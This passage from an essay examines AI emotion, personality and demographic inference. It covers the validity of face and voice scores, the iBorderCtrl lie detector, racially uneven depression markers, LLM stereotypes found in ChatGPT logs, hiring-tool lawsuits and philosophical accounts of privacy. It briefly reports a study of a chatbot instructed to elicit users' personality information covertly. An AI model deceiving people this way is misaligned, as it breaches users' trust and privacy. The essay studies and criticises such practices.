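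Both sides have a point. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But using a correlation of that size to guess whether someone feels an emotion more or less strongly than average would give the right answer only about 60% of the time, which is far too unreliable for judging an individual employee or suspect.

Other defenders have revised the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and argue that people also signal emotion through gaze, voice, posture and touch. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* suggests that jealousy, envy and regret probably lack a distinct facial expression. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* raises the possibility that sensitive cameras could detect facial patterns that human observers miss, but observers' labels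 could not confirm this.

The best data in defence of such scores come from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked the viewers what they felt. A model could predict the average feeling a video evoked from the average facial reaction to it, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.14 when the model used a single viewer's reaction.

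The correlation drops because people react differently. One American's reaction captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. Relying on one person's reaction therefore multiplies the correlation by about √0.145, or 0.38, which reduces it from 0.70 to 0.27, almost exactly the observed value. So a film studio could learn how a trailer makes audiences feel from a few hundred faces, but an interviewer who watches one face learns much less about what people in general would feel.

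The study compared each viewer's face with other viewers' reports, so it did not test how well a face reveals its owner's own feelings. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, after people in a pilot study said they had suppressed their reactions. Several of the researchers worked for Google or for Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-reading software. None of this undermines the finding about averages, but nobody tells people at work or at a border to be expressive, and they may have good reasons to suppress their reactions.

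### Adding voice and words

Systems that combine face, voice and words address part of Barrett and colleagues' criticism because they don't rely on the face alone. In *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rapid shift to such systems but still count variation between people and situations among the field's central challenges.

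Emotion is hard to infer when a person's signals conflict, and *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) notes that emotion benchmarks have often overlooked or deliberately avoided such cases. Newer benchmarks include them, and *EmoMM* (2026) also covers cases in which a channel is missing. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), models did worse when a speaker's words and tone of voice disagreed. The researchers attribute this to models having difficulty combining two conflicting channels, since the transcripts alone did not explain the drop. Human listeners also find such speech hard to judge.

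*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) investigates a "language shortcut", in which a model relies on what people say and neglects how they say it. It tests models on clips in which the words mislead. A small text-only model solved 45% of the candidate clips in a first version, which means that the words in those clips weren't very misleading. The final version keeps a clip only if most annotators who watch all of it choose the labelled feeling. The test can therefore include a sad person who says cheerful things if onlookers noticed the sadness, but it leaves out anyone who hides a feeling successfully.

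Models will keep improving on such benchmarks. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* reports that three Gemini models tested in early 2025 performed unevenly and were biased towards positive emotions. Today's models may well have neither problem. But a model that learns from observers' labels gets better at matching observers' judgements, and whether it also gets better at recognising feelings depends on how often those judgements were right.

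### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model's scores can also agree with the measure it is tested against because the model uses clues unrelated to the mental state. The news article *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez at the University of Barcelona examined the inner workings of personality classifiers to see whether this happens. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two collections of text. One consisted of essays by students who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. The other came from an online forum whose members stated their own type on the Myers-Briggs indicator, a popular 16-type personality test that many psychologists reject.

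The researchers then used a technique called integrated gradients to see which words drove each prediction. It starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how much each word changes the prediction. The models scored higher on the forum posts than on the essays, largely because people discussing personality types tend to mention their own, such as "INTJ", so the answer was often in the text. When the researchers masked these labels, performance dropped sharply, and few of the remaining influential words had any link to personality theory.

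The essays gave a better result. Words such as "family" and "home" counted towards agreeableness, and so did "hate". That looked like an error until the researchers read the word in context: one student hated it when their parents had to put up money for them. But many influential words concerned college life, so the models may have learned how personality shows among students and not among nurses or pensioners. Judged by accuracy alone, the forum models would have looked better, although they had learned the least about personality.

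### Personality from a photograph

Shortcuts are even harder to rule out in photographs. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue, 2025) estimated the Big Five personality traits of about 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn pictures. The estimates helped to predict business school rank, pay, seniority and career advancement, with about as much predictive power as race, attractiveness or educational background. The method builds on Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), who trained neural networks on photographs and questionnaires from about 12,000 volunteers. The networks' predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.24 on average, so the two shared about 6% of their variance.

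Predicting career success from pictures can't show that the pictures reveal personality. If recruiters favour people who look conscientious, looking conscientious will predict higher pay even for people who are careless. A LinkedIn picture also shows a haircut, a smile and perhaps a professional photographer's work, which may reflect money or ambition. Some of these choices may express personality, since a conscientious person might take more trouble over the picture. But in that case the model is detecting a choice about a photograph, which anyone can change once they know it matters.

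Critics see a return of physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov (2017) made this criticism of an earlier classifier that was said to recognise criminals from identity photographs. They noted that in the published examples the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals frowning. The criticism is only partly fair to Guenzel and colleagues, who report a statistical association and warn that employers' use of it could lead to discrimination. An employer who rejects an applicant because software rated her as neurotic from her face does deserve it, since she cannot answer a judgement that isn't based on anything she did.

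### Lie detection at the border

The European Union's iBorderCtrl project ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of public money. Before a trip, travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions over a webcam while software analysed their tiny facial movements. Human guards would later see a risk score that included the software's estimate of whether the traveller had lied.

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, tested the lie detector on about 30 volunteers, telling some to lie about the contents of a suitcase. It was correct about three-quarters of the time, and the developers hoped to reach 85%. With so few people, the result is compatible with a true accuracy from roughly 59% to 88%.

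The main problem, which a larger trial would not have solved, is that the researchers knew who was lying only because they had told those people to lie. Volunteers who lie on instruction risk nothing, whereas a smuggler risks prison, and an honest asylum seeker may be more frightened than either. The software may have detected the effort of playing a part. Even if it correctly classified 76% of liars and 76% of honest travellers, only about 3% of the people it flagged would be liars if one traveller in a hundred lied.

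The project tested its system on volunteers at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A reporter for The Intercept took the test at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered honestly, but the system classified four of her 16 answers as false. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued for the project's documents in March 2019. The EU's General Court granted him partial access in 2021, and the Court of Justice rejected his appeal for fuller access in 2023. The EU did not put the lie detector into regular use.

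### Four people who are hard to read

An actor playing a furious man may feel only concentration, so software that reports anger may be describing the character's mental state rather than the actor's. Actors' portrayals also cast doubt on the idea of a standard angry face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues analysed 604 photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker who sees a Porsche back into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, so even people whose job is to look convincing apparently don't reliably use the expressions that the software is built to detect.

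A woman who hides her grief at work presents the opposite problem. People learn to hide their feelings early. Barrett and colleagues describe preschoolers who smiled and thanked an adult who had given them a broken pair of sunglasses. If the woman hides her grief well, observers will label her calm. She will tick "fine" on the staff survey, have no diagnosis, and keep doing her job. Software that scored her as content would be correct by all four yardsticks but still be wrong about how she feels. Software that detected her grief would be valid, but it would also defeat her effort to keep it private. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional Privacy*, argues that critics have concentrated on the failures of emotion recognition and neglected what would happen to social life if it worked.

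Autistic people's expressions can be hard to read even when they aren't hiding anything. Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2016), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, asked autistic and non-autistic people to pose emotions and then asked others to identify them. Observers recognised the autistic participants' expressions less well. Autistic observers did no better than the rest, which suggests that these expressions vary from person to person rather than following a shared pattern that a separate model could learn. Software trained on observers' labels would repeat their misreadings and be scored as highly accurate for doing so. The burden of adapting usually falls on the autistic person. According to Barrett and colleagues, treatment often includes learning to recognise the standard facial expressions, although this training doesn't carry over well to real life.

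Finally, suppose a worker has drafted a resignation letter but has not decided whether to send it, and software reports a 70% probability that she intends to leave. She has not yet formed an intention that the score could measure. The score may still be a good forecast, if seven in ten people like her do leave, but that is a fact about a group rather than about her state of mind. The score can also cause the resignation it predicts. If her manager sees it and gives the interesting projects to someone else, she may well resign, and the developer will count the prediction as correct.

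### People misread each other too

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that human judgement is also unreliable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 2025) asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Strangers and five LLMs, all now well out of date, then labelled the same posts. The LLMs scored 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of the poster's own labels that were found. Strangers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28.

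The LLMs scored higher because they found more of the emotions that the authors had named, 50% against 29% for the more similar strangers. But their labels were no more reliable, with about 62% wrong in both groups. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports a bigger lead, with six LLMs averaging 81% against 56% for people. But those tests ask about fictional people, so knowing what most people would feel is enough to do well.

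Software may be an improvement where it replaces a stranger's guess. But a colleague who thinks someone looks annoyed can ask, and will usually accept the answer. A score goes into a file, where people who have never met the person may take it for a measurement. Checking it against a second system is not much of a safeguard, because two systems can agree and both be wrong. Li and colleagues found that LLMs generally agreed with one another more than human readers did, although most of the LLMs' labels didn't match the writers' own. And in many of the proposed uses, the software doesn't replace anyone's guess. For example, before such systems existed, no employer had someone watch every worker's face all day and write down what they seemed to feel.

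## Errors that fall unevenly on different groups

A system's overall accuracy doesn't show who its errors affect. In a hypothetical example, software looks for signs of distress in two groups of 1,000 people. Each group includes 100 people who are distressed, and the software classifies 900 people in each group correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed people it finds | 80 | 20 |
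| Distressed people it misses | 20 | 80 |
| Other people it wrongly flags | 80 | 20 |
| Other people it leaves alone | 820 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

The software misses 80% of the distressed people in group B but only 20% of those in group A. It is also four times as likely to flag someone who isn't distressed in group A as in group B. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for both groups and add that a flag is equally likely to be correct in either. The 90% isn't impressive, since software that never flagged anyone would also reach it.

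Which group is worse off depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an offer of counselling, group B is worse off, because 80 people who need help don't get it. Group A is worse off if a flag leads to a worse performance review.

Flagging people in group B at a lower score would find more of those who are distressed, but it would also wrongly flag many others, because the software is worse at telling distressed people from others in that group. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, then in group A the average distressed person scores 2.2 standard deviations above the average person who is not distressed, but in group B the difference is only 1.2. To find 80 of the 100 distressed people in group B, the software would have to wrongly flag about 335 others, compared with 80 wrongly flagged in group A.

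### Training data and labels

Unequal errors often start with the training sample. An algorithm learns by reducing its overall error, and a small group contributes little to that total. If a group makes up 5% of the sample, cutting its error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the overall rate by 0.5 percentage points. Cutting everyone else's rate from 10% to 9% lowers it by 0.95 points, so training favours the majority.

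Labels can also reflect the prejudices of the people who supply them. In one psychology experiment, white participants with stronger implicit racial bias saw more anger in racially ambiguous faces when they took them to be Black. In another, non-Black participants were better at telling real smiles from fake ones on white faces than on Black faces. Software trained on such judgements would learn to repeat them.

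*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018), an early study of commercial products, tested two face-analysis services on photographs of basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after Rhue controlled for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. A prejudiced prior would produce the same pattern, because a prior has the most influence when the evidence is weak. But Rhue compared only the services' outputs, so her results can't show whether the gap came from prejudiced labels, too few Black faces in the training data or something else.

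These products are no longer current, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion scores from its public service. The problem of labels remains, since observers still supply most of them. In Li and colleagues' study, strangers labelled posts slightly more accurately when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, so the choice of labellers affects whose feelings a model learns to recognise.

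### Signs of depression that hold for one group

More balanced data did not correct uneven errors in the best-known test on a mental state. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half white, who had completed a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers matched the two groups on age and gender.

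Earlier research found that people with depression write "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found this pattern among white participants but not among Black participants, who used these words more overall but didn't use them more when depressed. Language about self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging was also linked to depression in white participants but not in Black participants. A system that relies on these signs would tend to miss depressed Black users. It might also wrongly flag some who are not depressed, because they use "I" more overall.

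The researchers then trained one model on white participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text from Black participants. The table gives the correlation between predicted and self-reported depression.

| | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

With 434 people in each group, the gap between correlations of 0.392 and 0.132 is far too large to be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the first correlation places about 63% of people on the correct side of the average and the second about 54%. Training the model on Black participants' own language did not change its accuracy for them, and the resulting model worked better on white participants than on Black participants.

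Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they didn't measure, such as tone or speed of speech. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook posts are public and that people who face discrimination may discuss mental illness only in private. He also points out that BERT, the language model that supplied one set of features, was trained only on books and Wikipedia. Models trained on far more varied text might work better on Black people's writing.

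Both objections are reasonable. If De Freitas is right about public posts, a chatbot that people confide in might show a smaller gap, but software that scans public posts would still miss the people who hold back. Health officials have been testing such software to detect rising depression in a population early, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*. His point about newer models is plausible but still a prediction. He also warns that in his own research, many mental health apps responded less appropriately when people hinted at a problem than when they stated it outright. People who learn to speak indirectly about distress would fare worse with such apps, whatever their race.

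### Stereotypes as priors

An LLM learns associations between types of people and behaviours from its training text, and it can use them as priors when guessing about a stranger.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured where such guesses go wrong. People in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, along with their age, gender and country. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, and the median user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history.

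The researchers had the LLM Llama-3.3-70B remove every message in which it found an explicit statement about the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This left usable histories for 1,057 people. The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages and gave a short reason for each guess. The scores below are weighted F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores weighted by category size.

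| | LLM | Model trained on wording and style | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Redaction failed to hide country and gender. When the model settled on the right answer for either, the first 5% of the history was usually enough. For age, the median was 70%. The country score is less surprising given that many Brazilians write in Portuguese. Some place names may also have survived redaction and helped, since the methods section describes using name-detection software to count disclosures but the LLM to choose which messages to drop.

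The researchers read 600 of the reasons the model gave for its answers and found four recurring stereotypes. The model assumed that people who discuss technical subjects were men, that technically skilled people were Westerners, that fluent English speakers were Americans, and that people interested in current software or trends were young. An LLM's stated reasons may differ from the process that produced its answer, so its errors are better evidence than its reasons.

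The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and 50% of the women. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, and 56 of the 697 men for women. It didn't place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. It got the country wrong for a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis. Across all four countries, it got the country wrong for 200 people and placed 113 of them in the United States or Britain. Judging by the published precision figures, it placed about 60 others in India, so a bias towards the West can't explain all of these errors.

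Longer histories hardly improved the results for the people whom the model misclassified. It identified 46% of the women from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from all their messages. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The model identified none of the 18 people over 45 in this group from any of these records.

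Even a statistically accurate stereotype can produce errors that fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot about Linux are men. If the question is the only evidence, guessing "man" every time is the most accurate rule. It is right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 women. Correcting the model's estimate of how many women use Linux would not help these women unless the true share were above half.

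Country, gender and age are not mental states, but they are convenient to study because they have clear right answers. Researchers can count the errors in each group without the doubts that surround a questionnaire or an observer's label. The study came closest to testing inferences about what people think when it predicted the Indian group's religion and voting preference. The best F1 scores were 0.83 for religion, from YouTube searches, and 0.52 for voting preference, from ChatGPT histories. These results do not show that the model misjudges women's moods or older people's intentions.

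The finding is still relevant to inferring mental states, because an LLM that infers stress or loneliness also applies general knowledge about groups to one person. If it mistakes a 50-year-old woman for a young man, it may also start from wrong assumptions about what worries her. A separate test is needed to show whether this happens and how often.

Zaman and Garimella fully tested only one model, a compressed version of a 2024 release. In their preliminary comparison of four open models, accuracy on gender rose from 62% for the smallest to 76% for the largest, so today's best models may make fewer such errors. The researchers note that users who fit the stereotypes lose privacy, while others get a false profile. More accurate models would therefore expose more about the people who are now misread.

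### When decisions become data

Biased decisions can also create the records that seem to justify them. Suppose the company in the opening example follows up every flag and confirms 80 cases of distress in group A and 20 in group B. It then trains its next model on the confirmed cases. Its records show distress as four times as common in group A, although the true rates are equal. The new model will start from a higher prior for group A and flag more of its members, so the company will find still more cases there. This can happen even if nobody at the company is prejudiced and every recorded case is genuine.

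Errors can also accumulate in a worker's file. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, filed a complaint on behalf of a woman identified as D.K., who is Deaf and Pawnee and worked for the financial software company Intuit. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), Intuit used software to check how closely staff followed scripts when they spoke to customers, and the software misinterpreted D.K.'s deaf accent and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. The ACLU alleges that the resulting low score may later have counted against her when she applied for a promotion.

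### Hiring

The complaint mainly concerns Intuit's decision not to promote D.K. She had led a team for three seasons, with good reviews and a bonus each year, when Intuit asked her to record a video interview on HireVue's platform. She requested human captioning but, according to the ACLU, didn't get it. The feedback she received included advice to "practice active listening".

According to the ACLU, HireVue's technology uses speech recognition to turn an applicant's answers into text, a language model to interpret the text, and another model to score it against the skills the job requires. An error in the transcript affects both later steps. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. An applicant whose transcript is half wrong will look like a poor communicator even if she spoke well.

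HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint is based on a mistaken assumption, because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, software did not score this interview, and the remaining dispute is about captions and how people judged D.K.'s answers. That would not affect the earlier problem with the script score, since that software was Intuit's own.

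In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the ACLU asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Aon, one of the largest sellers of hiring tests. Applicants taking Aon's ADEPT-15 see pairs of statements and choose the one they agree with more, and the test uses each answer to select the next pair. It uses the answers to estimate 15 personality traits, ten of them based on the Big Five. Aon also sells a video interview tool that, as Legal Dive reports, uses AI to pick out remarks that correspond to the ADEPT-15 traits.

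The ACLU compared statements its client remembered from the test with items from questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism. The client remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face", and one of the questionnaires, the Autism Spectrum Quotient, has an item on the same ability. An answer that helps a clinician recognise autism may therefore lower an applicant's score on Aon's "Awareness" measure. The ACLU also argues that the "Positivity" and "Composure" scores overlap with signs of depression and anxiety.

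Aon has marketed its tests as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact", and it describes a case in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. That case is weak evidence about autism, because many autistic applicants don't disclose their diagnosis and the comparison covers disabilities of every kind. The ACLU's evidence is also indirect. The ACLU compares the wording of questions and cites research in which autistic people scored differently on similar tests, but it presents no ADEPT-15 results for autistic applicants.

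The Aon dispute has since reached the courts. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, dismissed a charge from an applicant who appears to be the ACLU's client and notified him that he could sue. In December 2025 he filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against Aon and MarketStar, the company that had rejected him. His lawyers say the tests shut applicants out before anyone reads their résumés. However, he reached interviews with a recruiter and sales staff, which he says went well, so he may find it hard to prove that the tests led to his rejection.

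A similar lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers, has got further. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen out applicants by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris notes that this is not a final ruling on the merits. If the claim is true, the software would harm people who stopped working because they were ill, and also people who stopped to care for a parent.

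### Is software easier to correct than an interviewer?

Defenders of these tools can argue that interviewers are biased too and that software is easier to check. An auditor can run the same program on thousands of recordings, change one feature at a time and measure the difference. Rhue did something like this from outside the companies, using only photographs. An interviewer who judges Black applicants to be angrier than white ones can't repeat his judgements on demand and may not know he makes them. Correcting a fault found in a software audit can also help every later applicant.

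This argument is strong when outsiders can access the software and know which group each person belongs to. Aon's own study of gridChallenge, its cognitive ability test, shows that a vendor can measure racial gaps. On average, every non-white group scored below white test-takers, and the gap was largest for Black test-takers. But according to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), it is unknown whether Aon or its customers have examined the test's effects on disabled people. The ACLU also reports that Aon disabled the public link to its technical documents sometime after the discrimination charge.

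Errors that affect disabled people are the hardest for auditors to measure. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Law360 that vendors largely ignore their products' effects on disabled people, more so than effects by race, gender or age. Even an employer that wanted to check would struggle because it would have too few cases. If 500 people apply and 2% are autistic, the employer has ten cases, assuming all ten disclose their autism. If five of them pass, the true pass rate for autistic applicants could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A vendor could pool results from many employers, and Aon, which administers more than 30 million assessments a year, has enough applicants to do so.

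Wide use also makes a test's faults more harmful. Someone harmed by a prejudiced interviewer can apply elsewhere, but a fault in a widely used test can harm the same applicant at one employer after another.

Even when people find a fault, they may be unable or unwilling to correct it. Rai and colleagues identified a large racial gap and tried the obvious remedy, but it didn't work. According to the ACLU, D.K. and her manager at Intuit worked out during her first year why her script score was low. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done to measure it more accurately, and the company took her off the phones.

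## Why an inference can invade privacy

Even a system that was equally accurate for every group could do harm, because an accurate inference may expose something that a person has chosen to keep to herself. Suppose that the woman who wanted help with her sick-leave note had used a chatbot run by her employer, and that it sent her manager a note saying she probably feels pressure to work while ill. Most people would say that this invades her privacy. The argument behind that judgement has three premises and a conclusion:

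1. Some facts about a person's mind are hers to disclose or withhold, and the pressure she feels at work is one of them.
2. She did not disclose it.
3. The system derived it from her message and passed it on, against the norms of asking for help with an email.
4. Therefore, her employer violated her privacy.

People often lose privacy without anyone wronging them, for example when a man talks in his sleep and his wife hears him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of privacy, which cover what people actually protect as private, from normative accounts, which treat privacy as morally valuable or as a right. The argument depends on a normative account because its conclusion is that the employer did something wrong.

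*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) adopts the philosopher Andrei Marmor's view that people have an interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves, including the ability to show different sides to different people. On this view, the woman should have a say in who learns about the pressure she feels. She may describe her fever to a doctor, complain about her manager to a friend, and show the manager only a finished handoff. The interest is only in reasonable control, because nobody can control everything that others think of them, and an airline pilot has no right to hide that he is too exhausted to fly. Whether a fact is a person's own to disclose therefore depends partly on who wants to know and why.

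### People infer such things every day

If an AI system infers from an employee's email that she feels under pressure, a colleague could have guessed the same thing, and nobody would call that a violation of privacy. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has raised this objection to privacy complaints about street cameras and brain-reading technology. He argues that if filming passers-by wrongs them and watching them from a window doesn't, there must be a relevant difference in how the camera and the neighbour at the window operate, and he finds none. Critics replied that the state has coercive power and keeps records, but Ryberg answered that this doesn't make the camera a violation of privacy.

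Prégent, who discusses this exchange in her doctoral thesis at Leiden University, thinks that emotion recognition does differ from the way people read each other's emotions. Someone who looks at a friend's face knows the situation, may be mistaken, and can reconsider when the friend smiles or explains. Software treats the same face as data for a diagnosis that the friend has no chance to influence. Prégent adds that small improvements can turn one practice into another, as when mobile phones became pocket computers that are only secondarily used for calls. The phone example shows that such a change is possible, but not that it has happened to emotion recognition. Prégent assumes that it has, because she is writing about future software that works perfectly.

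For today's flawed software, a better reply to Ryberg concerns what happens to the inference afterwards. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, points out that ten people who each see someone's shopping cart once are not the same as one party that records it ten times. Ten colleagues who each receive one email that sounds tired learn little and soon forget it. A system that keeps all ten emails can find a pattern that none of the colleagues could see. This reply is weaker against a chatbot that draws a single conclusion and then deletes it, because that chatbot is much closer to the colleague.

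### The behaviour was public

In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user when someone seemed to be in distress. The charity did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. It said privacy was not an issue because all the tweets were public. Angry Twitter users started a petition, and nine days after the launch Samaritans took the app offline for good.

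The charity's position has a respectable philosophical defence. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that someone who leaves a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right not to have it looked at, even if she didn't mean to. Rumbold and Wilson note that the same logic would cover anything viewers can infer from the picture. They reject the argument because they think people can't waive their right to privacy unintentionally. On their account, someone who tweets that she can't sleep has made her insomnia public, but she keeps her right to privacy about her depression if she didn't know her tweets could reveal it and wouldn't have wanted it known.

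This explains the anger at Radar well, but it makes the protection depend partly on ignorance. As more people learn what software can infer from their posts, fewer will be able to say they had no idea. The rest may have to argue that knowing about a risk is different from accepting it.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, takes the opposite side. According to his "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't realise that this means his kidneys are failing, and wouldn't want Tom to know, but Tom works it out. Every step was innocent, so Mainz can't see how the result could be a violation. If it were, he adds, having a thought could violate someone's rights.

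In Mainz's other example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that kind of truck mostly vote Republican, as Jones does. Mainz thinks Tim has done nothing wrong either, even though Jones wanted to keep his vote secret.

Mainz argues that people who waive their right over some information also waive it over whatever follows from it. This is hard to dispute in Smith's case, because his kidney failure follows from his dialysis, given what doctors know. But Jones's truck only makes one vote more likely. Mainz says that the type of inference makes no difference, but his argument about waiving rights is much weaker without the logical connection. Other philosophers argue that a prediction about as reliable as an X-ray of someone's safe can violate privacy just as the X-ray would. Few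 predictions of personality or emotion are that reliable.

The Inference Principle also covers less than a company would need. It applies to thoughts, not to records in a database, and Smith's openness with Tom doesn't entitle Tom to inform Smith's employer. So the principle might excuse a chatbot that only concluded that the woman felt under pressure, but not one that reported it to her manager. Mainz also accepts that Tom might have obtained the information illegitimately if he had asked about dialysis knowing that Smith didn't understand what the answer would reveal. Peters, Cerf and Matz tested a chatbot that drew out information about people's personalities under instructions not to reveal that it was doing so. A company that used a similar chatbot would have trouble defending itself even by Mainz's standards.

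### She consented to the data collection

The woman typed the message herself and presumably accepted the chatbot's terms of use. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues reasoned similarly, saying that help with emails was worth the intrusion on personal boundaries and that agreeing to it had been a choice.

*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) explains why such consent covers less than it seems to. Machine learning can draw conclusions from data that look harmless or irrelevant, so people can't anticipate which of their data need protection. Someone who agrees to hand over a message therefore hasn't given informed consent to everything a model might infer from it. But if the employer had told the woman what it would infer and who would receive the result, and she could have refused without penalty, her agreement would be a good answer to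 the privacy complaint. Whether companies' usual consent forms satisfy the law is a separate question.

People also consent to the use of their information for a particular purpose. Monteiro and colleagues' participants had typed most of their text for a task, and they generally objected when the system turned it into lasting claims about them. One had brainstormed about acting for a business class and found "acting" listed as a personal interest. Others had pasted in someone else's text or shared their account.

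Using a chatbot does not amount to consenting on someone else's behalf. A woman who asks how to deal with her manager's temper supplies evidence about the manager, who has not agreed to this. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz discuss such cases, in which what one person shares lets others learn personal things about someone else.

### A false inference reveals no fact

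If the woman felt no pressure and offered to finish the handoff because she enjoys the work, the system has revealed nothing about her mind. Mainz finds it strange to think that producing a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy. The argument as stated does fail in this case, because it starts from facts that are hers to disclose, and a false inference discloses none. This wrong is better described as misrepresentation. It also calls for a different remedy. Correcting the report can repair the wrong when the report is false, but if it were true, her manager would still know how she felt.

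Still, false inferences can invade privacy. The interest in self-presentation that Marmor describes doesn't depend on truth, and a false report about the woman's feelings also takes away some of her control over how her manager sees her. Correcting a false inference may also require revealing more private information. An employee whom software wrongly flags as disengaged because she logs off early may have to tell her employer that she has a sick parent to clear her name. And whoever runs the system doesn't know in advance which of its inferences are true, so trying to infer someone's feelings can be intrusive even when the result is wrong, just as searching a diary for secrets is intrusive even if it contains only shopping lists.

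### Control, access and context

The argument's third premise refers to the norms of the setting, but not every account of privacy gives norms a role. On the classic control account, people have privacy as long as they can determine who learns what about them. On access accounts, privacy depends on whether others can reach the information or have reached it. On Nissenbaum's account, contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. These norms specify who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist in confidence, but not with the patient's employer.

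Suppose a woman is tense at work and would rather nobody knew. The table, which largely follows Prégent's analysis, shows what four versions of these accounts imply for her case.

| Account | A colleague notices her tension | New software stores a tension score that nobody reads | Her manager reads the score under a long-standing company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control: did she lose control over who can know? | Violation | Violation | Violation |
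| Actual access: did someone find out? | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| Restricted access: did someone find out without authorisation? | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Contextual integrity: did the information flow against the setting's norms? | No violation | Violation unless the new practice can be justified | Depends on how one judges the policy |

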